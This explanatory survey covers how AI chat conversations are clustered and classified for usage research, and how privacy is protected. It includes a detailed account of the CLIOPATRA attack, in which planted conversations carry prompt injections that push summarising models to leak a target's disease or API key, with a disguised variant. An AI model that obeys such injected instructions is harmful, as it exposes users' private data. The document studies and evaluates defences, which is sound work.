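The main alternative to open clusters is a classifier. Handa and colleagues used one for the first Anthropic Economic Index paper, with categories from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks people do in each occupation.

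O\*NET has 19,530 task descriptions, too many for Claude to consider at once. The researchers therefore used Clio's method for building hierarchies to sort the tasks into 474 middle-level groups and 12 top-level groups. For each conversation, a small model first decided whether it might involve an occupational task. If so, Claude chose one of the 12 top groups, then a group within it, and finally a single task. Claude had about 40 options on average at each of the last two steps.

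Choosing in stages makes the job manageable, but a wrong choice near the top leads Claude away from the right task. The researchers checked the results on 150 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for the final task.

A task also doesn't reveal the user's job. A conversation about planning one's own diet may count towards dietitians' work, and the quiz question could well count towards teachers' work. When several occupations share a task, the method divides its conversations equally among them, even if one of them uses Claude far more than the rest.

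### Whether clusters give the same totals

Handa and colleagues also tested whether labelling clusters could replace labelling individual conversations. They clustered about 2.8 million conversations from late 2024, assigned each cluster to an O\*NET task, and compared the totals with those from labelling conversations one by one.

The table gives the lowest correlations found across different cluster sizes. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the shares, while the Spearman correlation compares only their order from largest to smallest.

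| Level of detail | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories, such as computing and mathematics | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Individual occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Individual tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Clusters are therefore good enough for estimating how much of Claude's use relates to computing or education, but unreliable for identifying which particular tasks are most common. One reason is that O\*NET contains many near-duplicate tasks, such as troubleshooting network problems and initial debugging, so the two methods can assign the same work to different tasks. The difference disappears once both tasks are counted as computing.

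The two methods were compared on different samples. The clustered sample came from different dates, left out conversations that safety systems had flagged, and included conversations unrelated to work. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. A high correlation between the methods also doesn't prove that either is right, since Claude made the judgements in both.

### When each method works better

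Open clusters are better for finding patterns that nobody thought to look for, such as the spam network. Anthropic would have had little reason to create a category in advance for many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on one topic, but Clio grouped their conversations anyway. A classifier with a fixed list of categories would have put these conversations under marketing, where they would have looked normal.

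Fixed categories are better for counting than clusters, which Anthropic acknowledges will differ between two runs on the same data. Claude may describe the same activity in several ways, which splits it between clusters, or k-means may group several small activities together. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release separately. If "fix broken code" fell from 8% to 5% between two runs, people may have needed less help with bugs, or some of those conversations may have moved to a cluster called "improve existing code".

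A classifier can apply the same definition every month. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work. The share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) used the same definition of collaboration as earlier editions, so it could track whether people were collaborating with Claude more or less than before.

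Even then, the comparison is only fair if the same model applies the definition each time, or if someone checks that its replacement gives similar answers. An analyst could also keep the old cluster centres and assign new conversations to them. That would make the counts easier to compare, but any new activity would go into the closest old cluster, so the method would lose its main advantage.

Fixed lists have the same weakness. O\*NET describes American jobs as they existed when its compilers wrote the entries, so it has no entries for work that AI has created since. A "none of these" option shows how much doesn't fit the list, but not what it is.

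It is usually best to use both fixed categories and clusters, so that the clusters show what each of the classifier's categories contains. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index used fixed categories to show that personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It used clusters to show which Claude Code tasks grew most at weekends, including quantitative trading, gaming and designing AI agents.

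A provider can also use clusters to decide which classifiers to build. If it finds a cluster of fake letters about a bus lane, it can write a definition of such letters and build a classifier to track them.

### Open-source versions

Anthropic published Clio's prompts and most of its settings, so others have been able to build similar tools. *Kura*, by jxnl, is a free library for companies that want to find common complaints and requests in their own chatbot's records. *Using Language Models to make sense of Chat Data* explains how to build a simplified version.

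*Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) describes a closer copy, whose code can run entirely on a user's own computer. Phylliida used it with Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to sort about 400,000 conversations, and put the results online. Visitors can read the individual conversations in a cluster to check whether its name fits, which outside researchers can't do with Claude's traffic. The copy can expose weaknesses in the method, but its error rate may differ from Anthropic's because the model and the users are different.

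### Long agent sessions

Clio was designed for chats, where a short summary can usually cover most of what happened. An agent's record is much longer and more varied. A typical Claude Code session has about four rounds. In each round, the user's message sets off around ten actions, such as reading files or running commands, and Anthropic reports that Claude writes 2,400 words on average. If the user asks for a bug fix and the agent also deletes a database, a summary of the request would leave out the deletion.

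One way to handle long sessions is to use only the beginning. *TraceDance* (2026) applied a method based on Clio's to 10,000 Claude Code sessions and 10,000 from another agent, OpenClaw. When a session gets too long for the model, the agent's software may replace the earlier part with a summary (compaction). *TraceDance* described such sessions using only the text before the first compaction. This should usually capture what the user wanted at the start, but it misses anything the agent did later.

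The study also set *k* to 20, with an average of 1,000 sessions per cluster. That suits a broad survey of what people use agents for, but would be far too coarse for finding a small group of attackers.

Splitting each session into parts keeps more detail. *FileGram* (2026), which studies how people work with files on a computer, uses a model to divide each session into two to five episodes, such as surveying documents and then drafting a report. It summarises and clusters the episodes instead of whole sessions, so one session can belong to several clusters. It also replaces k-means with a method that merges similar clusters until none are similar enough to join. The analyst sets the similarity threshold, which determines the number of clusters.

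When a session has several parts, how common something is can be measured in more than one way. *Gym-Anything* (2026) examined 2,981 attempts by agents to complete tasks in ordinary software. For each pattern of behaviour, it calculated the share of steps that showed it and the share of attempts that included it at all. Problems such as failed logins took up 23% of the steps in failed attempts and 4% in successful ones. Agents abandoned the software's normal interface for another tool at least once in 38% of failed attempts and 19% of successful ones. For a dangerous action that takes a single step, the share of attempts would be much more informative, because the share of steps would be close to zero.

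Fixed categories can also apply to single steps. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) breaks a record into rounds, each covering what the agent observed, thought and did. A model labels the behaviour using a prepared list, and the tool then divides the record into sections and summarises each one. An analyst could use such labels to count how often agents ignored an error, even if no user complained.

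Agents also make it harder to tell who the user is. When one Claude Code session starts another, the first writes instructions that the second receives as a user message. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that such messages may look just like human ones. A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, but the analysis covered only seven of METR's technical staff. In a large sample, a facet about "the user's overall request" could partly describe instructions that models wrote for other models.

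Checking the labels is also harder than it is for short chats. Anthropic says that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answers. For its nine kinds of work, the company compared its classifier's labels with automatic records of what happened in each session. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed changes to code. This is good evidence that Claude changed some code, but the records can't confirm whether the user wanted to repair a program or break into one.

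## How privacy is protected without a formal guarantee, and how that fails

Analysts who use Clio for research see only clusters, so users' privacy depends on what the clusters' names and descriptions reveal. Tamkin and colleagues wanted these to reveal nothing about any identifiable person, or about a small group or specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. A mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy is hard to apply to free text, so the team built four imperfect safeguards, hoping that each would catch most of what the others missed.

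### The four layers

Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her write to her manager. She names the bakery where she works and says she has just learned that she has epilepsy.

The first safeguard is an instruction to the summarising model to leave out identifying details. Suppose a user wants help telling the bakery where they work that they have epilepsy. A good summary would be "write a message telling an employer about a medical condition". A worse one would mention epilepsy, and the worst would also name the bakery.

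Clio then groups similar summaries and applies the aggregation threshold, which drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Anthropic says this is because rare topics might be specific to one person. The minimum number of accounts matters because the woman might return to the subject in 60 conversations, which could otherwise form a cluster about her alone.

If the cluster is large enough, a model writes a name and description for it, again with instructions to leave out private information. A detail from a single conversation should usually disappear at this step, since the name has to fit most of the cluster. Finally, another model, the privacy auditor, rates each name and description, and Clio removes any that score too low.

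Three of these four layers depend on Claude models following similar instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. If each of the three missed 10% of private details, only one detail in 1,000 would get past all of them if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten would if they all missed the same details. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that related failures could let private details through.

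### Anthropic's own tests

The auditor uses a five-point scale based on how many people a text could describe.

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group | A request for help with a CV that includes the person's name |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to visit family in a named town |
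| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | The difference between two Python data types |

Anthropic considers a score of 3 or more acceptable. The researchers ran the auditor on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

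That is a large improvement, but 5,000 conversations produce few clusters. If the average cluster held 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, there would have been only about 50 descriptions to check. Even with no failures among 50, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

The result also depends on the auditor's accuracy. To test it, the researchers took 607 safe descriptions from a real Clio run and made 630 unsafe ones by inserting fictional private information. The auditor classified 98% of these 1,237 examples correctly and got about 25 wrong. The inserted information included names, addresses and financial details, so the test mainly shows that the auditor can spot obviously private details. It is weaker evidence that the auditor can spot ordinary facts that identify someone only in combination.

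The scale also measures how identifiable a person is, not how sensitive the subject is. Under the auditor's instructions, a description of severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because nothing in it points to anyone. This makes sense when the reader is a stranger, but a score of 4 is also acceptable, even though someone with the right context could recognise the person described, and a colleague or former partner may well have that context.

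### When summaries quote users

A model could leak a private detail by copying it into a description. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured how often this happens by planting made-up strings, called canaries, in data and checking whether they appeared in the output.

Mehta generated 3,000 one-message conversations on 24 topics. Each had a 60% chance of containing canaries, such as a fake email address or phone number. K-means divided the conversations into 54 clusters, and a program described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one.

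The risk to any one person was much lower than this suggests. Almost every description exposed somebody, but each quoted only a few conversations, so together they revealed only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, or 2.8%.

Mehta then set a minimum cluster size of 25 conversations and added a program that removed anything resembling an email address, phone number, US postcode or canary. Nothing leaked after that. The number of published clusters fell by 41%, from 54 to 32. The remaining clusters still contained 93% of the planted strings, so the minimum size probably removed only about 7% of the conversations, but those covered many of the less common topics.

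*CanaryBench* did not test the two defences separately, but redaction seems to have prevented most of the leaks. The minimum size removed 22 clusters. If the clusters were otherwise the same in both runs, at least 28 of the 50 leaking clusters met the minimum size, and only redaction could have stopped those from leaking.

The test was easy for the redaction program because it was set up to recognise the form of the planted strings. Mehta acknowledges that such a program would miss a description of a developer in a named city who announced a start-up on a certain date. The benchmark counted only exact copies as leaks, so a paraphrase of someone's medical history would not have counted. It also used invented messages instead of real conversations, in which people may reveal who they are gradually over many turns.

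The 50 out of 52 figure shows why it matters that Clio tells its models to summarise and leave out private details. It also shows why a minimum size does little to protect privacy if the description quotes people. Because Clio gives that instruction, the figure is not an estimate for Clio. Mehta's experiment also didn't involve anyone trying to cause a leak.

### Planting conversations to expose someone else's

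Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, studied what a determined attacker could do. (Kairouz works at Google and also helped to design Urania, the alternative to Clio that uses differential privacy.)

The attacker wants to find out which of 47 diseases a target has mentioned to the chatbot, and already knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size. They can open accounts and read the published cluster descriptions, but can't read other people's conversations or break into the provider's systems.

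The attacker first plants conversations that resemble what the target probably wrote. These also contain instructions for the models that will later summarise them, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker plants one conversation fewer than the minimum cluster size, so Clio publishes the cluster only if the target's conversation joins it.

If the minimum cluster size is 50, the published cluster contains one conversation from the target and 49 from the attacker. The planted instructions push the model that writes the cluster's description to include the target's medical history. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for facts they already know about the target and learns the disease from the matching one.

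The researchers tried this on a local copy of Clio, which put no real users at risk. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, with real conversations from WildChat. For comparison, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 guess each disease from the known facts and the list of 47, without output from Clio. The table shows the results with Claude models.

| Method | WildChat conversations | Known symptoms | Diseases identified, out of 100 targets |
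|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without Clio's output | None | 1 | 22 |
| Text search of the descriptions, guessing if it fails | 1,000 | 1 | 34 |
| A model reads the descriptions, guessing if it finds nothing | 1,000 | 1 | 39 |
| Text search, answering only when sure | 1,000 | 1 | 17 |
| Text search, answering only when sure | 1,000 | 5 | 26 |
| Text search, answering only when sure | 10,000 | 5 | 8 |
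| Text search, answering only when sure | 100,000 | 5 | 2 |

The best result, 39 out of 100, includes some lucky guesses. The 17 found by the attacker who answered only when sure are clearer evidence of a leak, because all of those answers were correct and guessing would have got about four of them right. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen models instead of the Claude models Anthropic uses.

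The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew, because the planted ones were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. At 100,000 conversations it worked on only two targets. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues consider even two successes serious, because the attacker can be certain about those two people.

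### Why the layers failed together

The leak began at the first layer, where Claude Haiku 3 summarised the target conversations. The disease appeared in 49% of its summaries and the person's gender in 53%. Tamkin and colleagues had found private information in only 1.5% of summaries, but on their scale, a disease mentioned without the person's name would usually count as safe.

Across four families of models, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters, and the auditor likewise rated none of them as a privacy violation. More than half received a 5. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common information, and that the symptoms were generic. The result was the same when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor in every case.

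Each of those explanations is reasonable if the reader knows nothing about the target. A description of a middle-aged man with a stiff neck and a history of meningitis could fit many people, but an attacker who planted the rest of the cluster knows that it fits only one. The auditor receives only the finished description, which doesn't show that 49 of the 50 conversations are fake.

People could disagree about whether this counts as a failure by Clio's own standards. Its instructions list names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses as examples of what to omit, but don't mention diseases. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's claim to preserve privacy was much broader than that list.

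Another test used information that is plainly secret. In 100 conversations made from a template, a user asked for an app and included an API key, which works like a password for software. An attacker who knew the company's name and the type of app recovered the key in 56 cases, even though a random 24-character string is practically impossible to guess. The template made this easier because it included an instruction for the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly.

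Because a human reviewer might notice a description that contains one patient's details, the researchers also tried a disguised attack, in which the description looked like an ordinary request but still revealed the disease. With Claude models and 1,000 conversations, the disguised attack worked on 25 targets and the undisguised one on 26.

In *Research highlight*, Ted, a privacy researcher and consultant, notes that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes offer weak protection against people who can add records. He criticises the 2024 paper for overlooking such attacks. He also suggests that Clio may not need a formal guarantee in practice, because it analyses only a sample of conversations and Anthropic was not sharing the results publicly. But he objects that the paper presented the design as safe regardless of these conditions.

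### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial audit

One of those conditions changed in August 2026, when Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. It published them with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do.

The threat model covers four harms:

- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness
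- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group
- linking an organisation to activity that isn't public, such as an unannounced product

The imagined attacker is competent, has the best available AI models, and knows how Clio works and how the study was set up. They can also use anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, including social media and public records. An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Anthropic would worry much more about an attacker identifying 20 people who might want to end a relationship than 20 who might like swimming.

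This standard is stricter than the auditor's five-point scale because it takes outside knowledge into account. Finding out a target's disease would clearly violate it. But it considers only public knowledge, which leaves out some plausible attackers, such as a former husband who may know about symptoms his ex-wife never mentioned online.

Anthropic gave this threat model and the pilot's clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The group had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It could not identify any user or find any other violation of the threat model.

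The linking method did match one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that software. The match revealed nothing about who was using the software. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the method on its own data before future releases.

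The audit is good evidence that strangers can't easily identify people from these particular clusters. Cluster descriptions also give strangers much less information than full transcripts do. Anthropic had earlier published a set of full interview transcripts, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes using AI agents to re-identify participants.

But the Imperial group examined the results only after Anthropic's staff had manually reviewed every cluster. It also didn't plant conversations and check whether doing so exposed anyone. The audit therefore can't show whether the attack in *CLIOPATRA* would work on the real system.

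### Whether planting conversations is practical

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what it would achieve. The company reveals the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, be grouped into the same cluster, and get past automated and human review.

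Anthropic considered dishonest researchers separately. These researchers never run Clio themselves, so their main opportunity is to design a study that extracts private information. Anthropic reviews each design and tests it on WildChat first, where a suspicious question should be noticeable from the results.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the same person could plant conversations and read the results. A researcher, or a friend of one, could know the study's questions and write conversations to suit them. That person might also be able to predict which dates the study would sample, since METR's sample, for example, straddled a model release. Annamalai and colleagues add that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert large numbers of conversations, perhaps millions, and that Anthropic's reports describe malicious users operating on a large scale.

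Neither the threat model nor the audit deals with this combination, but random sampling would be a serious obstacle even for an insider. Suppose people have a billion conversations with Claude during the sampling period, and Anthropic analyses 250,000 of them, or one in 4,000. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would need to plant about 196,000.

The target's conversation must also be in the sample, which the attacker can't control. If the target mentioned the disease in only one conversation, the chance that it is sampled is one in 4,000. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did with 100,000 conversations, the overall chance of success would be about one in 200,000. The experiments always included the target's conversation.

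The danger is greater when the sample covers most of the available conversations. A clinic that used an open-source copy of Clio on all 10,000 of its chatbot's records would be much closer to the experiment's conditions. If the clinic published the descriptions, anyone who could use the chatbot could try the attack.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic responded by acknowledging the overall risk from this type of attack. It told them it was exploring better filters for private information in summaries and cluster descriptions, as well as restrictions on who can use Clio. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough, because attackers can change how they disguise the information. But in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes to expand outside access, which would make it harder to rely on trusting everyone involved.

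### What thresholds hide

How much rare misuse the aggregation thresholds hide depends on the size of the sample. If *N* is the total number of conversations, *n* the number in the sample and *m* the minimum cluster size, the expected number of conversations from a campaign reaches the minimum when the campaign's size is:

*M* = *m* × *N* / *n*

If a company samples 250,000 out of a billion conversations and sets a minimum of 50, a campaign needs 200,000 conversations to reach that minimum on average. The table shows how this number changes with the minimum and the sample size.

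| Minimum cluster size | Campaign size needed with 250,000 sampled | Campaign size needed with 1,000,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 50 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |

These are averages, so a campaign of 200,000 conversations would have only about an even chance of reaching the minimum of 50. It would need nearly 250,000 to have a 95% chance. Even then, k-means would have to put the conversations in a cluster of their own. If it split them evenly between two clusters, both would probably be too small.

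The 3,000 fake letters about the bus lane show how much this depends on total traffic. If the provider had 10 million conversations that month, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 75 of the letters, enough to pass a minimum of 50. If it had a billion, the same sample size would yield less than one letter on average, with a 47% chance of containing none.

A bigger sample doesn't reveal misuse from a single account, such as one person spending a month trying to get help with a biological weapon, because the analysis still hides anything that comes from fewer than the minimum number of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their safeguards may also hide some important but harmless topics, including discussions of certain public figures and organisations.

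Thresholds also affect comparisons between groups, because Anthropic suppresses small overlaps between categories. Suppose 250 of 250,000 sampled conversations (0.1%) are in a certain language. If a tenth of those involve bad medical advice, that makes 25 cases, which is too few to report if the minimum is 50. The cases may still count towards a cluster that covers all languages, but the results wouldn't show that the problem was unusually common in this language.

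Readers can sometimes work out a missing number from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, which means the last conversation showed high frustration. The company doesn't consider this a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters, which keeps their conversations in the totals, but the new description has to cover several activities. If the bus-lane campaign were merged into a cluster called "write persuasive letters and speeches", readers couldn't tell from the name that it was there.

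Raising the minimums, as Anthropic plans to do after the Imperial audit, would make small campaigns even harder to see. If a minimum rose from 50 to 500, a campaign would need two million conversations to be seen, up from 200,000. Anthropic could offset this by analysing ten times as many conversations, which would cost little at Clio's prices. But each user's conversations would then be ten times as likely to be sampled, which would weaken one of the best protections against planted conversations.

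Selecting a subject before sampling involves a similar trade-off. If 1% of a billion conversations concern politics, Anthropic could select those 10 million and sample 250,000 of them, or one in 40. The sample would contain about 75 of the 3,000 letters. But an attacker interested in someone's political views would need to plant only about 2,000 conversations instead of nearly 200,000.

Enforcement runs don't use the thresholds, so they may find campaigns that are too small to appear in any of Anthropic's published research.

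## Formal privacy guarantees and what they cost

Clio's safeguards failed against planted conversations because they did not account for what an attacker might already know. Differential privacy limits what any result can reveal about one record, even to an attacker who wrote all the others. It adds random noise to the results, and that noise also hides small groups.

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy too difficult to apply to Clio's free-text descriptions. Liu and colleagues reply that Clio's safeguards may work less well with future models. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, add that this makes such systems hard to audit.

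### What the guarantee promises

Let *D* be a set of records and *D′* the same set with one record added or removed. An analysis *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

The formula uses probabilities because the noise can make the same data give different results. The formula requires any result to be almost as likely without a given record as with it.

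The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. If δ is zero and ε is 1, no published result can justify raising that estimate above 2.7%. With an ε of 5 the limit is 60%, and with an ε of 17 the attacker could become almost certain.

δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, and it must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. For example, a program that published each conversation in full with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the formula with δ set to one in a million, but given a million conversations, it would expose one on average.

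### Noise on a single count

The simplest private analysis is a count with noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its spread depends on a scale *b*:

*b* = (the most that one protected record can change the count) ÷ ε

The noise is within 3*b* of zero about 95% of the time. Suppose a provider counts the fake letters about the bus lane in its sample and finds 75. If each person has only one conversation in the data, adding or removing a person changes the count by at most 1. With ε at 1, *b* is also 1, so the published number will usually be between 72 and 78.

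If the provider wants to protect a person who may contribute up to 20 conversations, removing that person could lower the count by 20. The noise scale therefore rises to 20, and the published number will usually be anywhere from 15 to 135. The same noise would hardly affect a count of 25,000 coding conversations, so differential privacy reduces accuracy much more for rare activities than for common ones.

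### One conversation or one person

The provider could keep the noise at 1 by protecting each conversation instead of each person, but a person's guarantee would then weaken with every conversation they have. For a person with 20 conversations, an ε of 1 per conversation becomes 20 in total, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 485 million. Someone who discussed an illness every day for three weeks would have almost no protection, even though someone who discussed it once would be well protected.

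Descriptions of these systems can blur the difference between protecting one conversation and protecting all of a user's conversations. Knop and Liu describe Urania as limiting "any single user's contributions", but its proof covers one conversation. Liu and colleagues leave the broader protection to future work.

To protect users, a provider has to limit how much each one can contribute to the results. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up each user's contributions and scales them down if the total exceeds a fixed limit. A low limit reduces the noise needed for privacy but underrepresents heavy users, who may matter most in a study of emotional reliance on chatbots or of automated misuse.

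Protecting every user would still leave out some of the people they write about. *PIMENTO* (2026), a paper on querying private text, points out that differential privacy needs a clear definition of an individual's contribution, which is difficult to give for free text. If three siblings each ask a chatbot about their mother's dementia, information about her appears in three accounts that belong to other people.

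### How Urania works

Like Clio, Urania begins by summarising and embedding each conversation. It then adds noise wherever information about the conversations could reach the published result.

Urania starts with a list of about 200 keywords. In the main experiments, software picked three to five distinctive terms from each conversation. Urania then added noise to each term's count and kept only the terms whose noisy counts passed a threshold, and a model shortened the list. Liu and colleagues also tried having a model pick the terms, and building the list from public WildChat conversations.

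A private version of k-means then finds the cluster centres, adding noise so that no single conversation can move a centre much. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and keeps these assignments secret, because publishing them would reveal which conversations were in the data. It also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.

For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversation summaries and chooses up to five keywords from the list for each summary. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to every count. Because one conversation can change up to five counts, the noise scale is 5/ε. If an empty cluster passes the size check by chance, Urania gives it random keywords, so a few published clusters may not describe any actual conversations.

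Finally, a model writes a title and description from the most frequent keywords alone. It never receives a conversation or a summary, so it can't copy a private detail from one. An instruction hidden in a planted conversation can at most affect which five keywords that conversation contributes.

Two mathematical properties make the whole process private:

- Further work on a private result uses up no more privacy, provided it doesn't go back to the data. The last model can therefore write whatever it likes about the keywords.
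- When several private steps use the same data, their ε values add up. The total is the *privacy budget*.

### What Urania kept and lost

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M against Simple-Clio, their simplified copy of Clio, which has no formal privacy guarantee. The table shows how many of Simple-Clio's topics Urania also found, and how often a model comparing pairs of summaries rated Urania's better. The ε totals include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

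| Total ε | Share of Simple-Clio's topics found | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not tested |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

The loss of topics is severe even at an ε of 5, which is a fairly weak privacy guarantee. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting but only 300 at the strictest, partly because the private k-means put many centres far from any real conversations. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that some types of conversation systematically drop out, but their test couldn't show which.

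The judge's preference for the private summaries is surprising. Knop and Liu suggest that frequent, general keywords make summaries more concise and focused. But both sets of summaries were poor. When a model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

The examples also suggest that the judge may have favoured vague labels. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, Simple-Clio produced the label "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" was not on its keyword list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human judges might detect such losses more readily than models.

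The researchers also tested Urania and Simple-Clio for leaks, using 100 invented conversations, one of which was about a sensitive health topic. They ran each system 200 times, including that conversation in half of the runs, and tried to tell from the summaries whether it had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio.

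Knop and Liu call these results clear, but with 100 runs of each kind, chance could move a score by about 0.08. The test therefore doesn't show that Urania leaks less. It also used an ε of 21, at which the mathematical guarantee is very weak.

Better evidence comes from a stronger attack, in which Annamalai and colleagues tried their planted conversations on a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of diseases. With Claude models, they extracted the correct disease 48% of the time at an ε of 25 and 65% of the time at an ε of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise can evidently help in practice even when the formal guarantee is weak. But Knop and Liu go too far in saying that the design makes leaks through prompt injection impossible, because the protection depends on ε.

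### Why rare events disappear

Liu and colleagues suggest that a provider could use such a system to detect uses that break its safety policies. This could work for common violations, but the formal privacy guarantee prevents the system from reliably detecting a single case.

Suppose a private analysis raises a false alarm about bioweapons in one run out of 1,000 when nobody has asked about them. If one person has one conversation about them and ε is 1, the chance of an alarm can rise to at most 2.7 in 1,000. This limit applies however good the model or design is, because an alarm that depended on one conversation would reveal that the conversation existed.

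The limit loosens as the number of conversations grows. In theory, near-certain detection becomes possible at seven conversations with an ε of 1, and at 173 with an ε of 0.04.

Practical methods need many more. The formula for Urania's keyword threshold gives the number of conversations that must contain a term for it to have roughly an even chance of being kept. The table assumes a δ of one in a million and five keywords per conversation.

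| What the guarantee protects | ε for this step | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 66 conversations |
| One conversation | 0.1 | 541 conversations |
| One person with up to 20 conversations | 1 | 1,313 people |

A threshold of 66 is not much higher than the minimum cluster size of 50 in the earlier examples, so a formal guarantee doesn't have to hide much more than Clio already does. The 75 fake letters in the sample would probably pass this threshold, but they could not pass the other two, even though 3,000 accounts took part in the campaign.

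Even a keyword on the list may not appear in a description, because Urania uses only the most frequent keywords in each cluster. A provider could add "nerve agent" to the list by hand without using any of the privacy budget. But if three conversations about nerve agents fell into a large cluster about chemistry homework, the description would still be about homework.

An enforcement team has to find individual accounts, which differential privacy prevents. A provider could publish private statistics while letting a small team search the records without added noise, but users would still have to rely on access controls for that search.

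### Follow-up questions use up the budget

An analyst who finds an odd cluster will usually want to ask more about it, such as which countries the conversations came from or whether the model refused. Each question uses more of the privacy budget. Ten questions about the same conversations, each with an ε of 0.5, add up to 5. If the total must stay within 1, each question gets only 0.1, and the noise is five times as large.

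Privacy loss adds up across regular reports if the guarantee protects people rather than single conversations. A conversation from March appears only in March's figures, so protecting it uses no extra privacy budget in April. But many people return each month, and someone who appears in twelve monthly reports, each with an ε of 1, has a total ε of 12 for the year.

The reports are also hard to compare, because Urania, like Clio, finds new clusters each time it runs. Razeghi's alternative measures concepts from a list fixed in advance. A model then writes the text from the noisy totals, and a program rejects any number or ranking in the text that doesn't match those totals. Razeghi tested this on consumer complaints, product reviews and restaurant reviews.

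### Newer designs from Google

Two papers from October 2026 try to recover some of the detail that Urania loses. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the embeddings and private k-means. Its system counts keywords across all the records, adds noise to the counts, and gives the common keywords to a model, which proposes a set of topics. The system then sorts the records into these topics and repeats the process within each one.

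Cohen and colleagues found that a judge could match records to their cluster descriptions more accurately with CALLIOPE than with Urania. As the privacy setting gets stricter, fewer keywords remain and the topics become broader. If none remain, the model generates topics from its general knowledge. This avoids nonsense, but it could produce a sensible-looking list with almost no basis in the data.

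Cohen and colleagues' test data for CALLIOPE included banking questions, film reviews and news articles, but no chatbot conversations. Running CALLIOPE on about a million short requests cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania. CALLIOPE also protects single records in these tests. Cohen and colleagues say that how to update the topics without exhausting the privacy budget is an open problem.

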